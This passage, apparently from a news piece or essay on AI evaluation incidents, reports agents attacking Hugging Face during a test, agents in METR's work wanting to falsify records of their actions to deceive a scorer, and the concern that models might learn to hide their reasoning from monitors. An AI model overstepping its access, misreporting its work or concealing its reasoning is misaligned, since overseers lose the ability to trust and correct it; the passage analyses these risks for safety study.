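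The failures at Hugging Face and AISI are also weak evidence that a more capable agent would fail. Both came to light because the agents left traces that somebody eventually noticed, and AISI is now searching its older tests for any cases it missed. OpenAI says its system for reading agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. METR found that many of the agents wanted to falsify the record of their actions to deceive the scorer but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which made them easy to monitor. A better planner might take more care to hide what it is doing, especially if, as Byrnes fears, penalizing models for what their reasoning reveals teaches them to conceal it.

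Greater ability could also have prevented the attack. An agent that understood the test better would have realised that the scorer would accept the answer it already had. It would have submitted that answer without attacking Hugging Face, and OpenAI would probably have recorded a pass.
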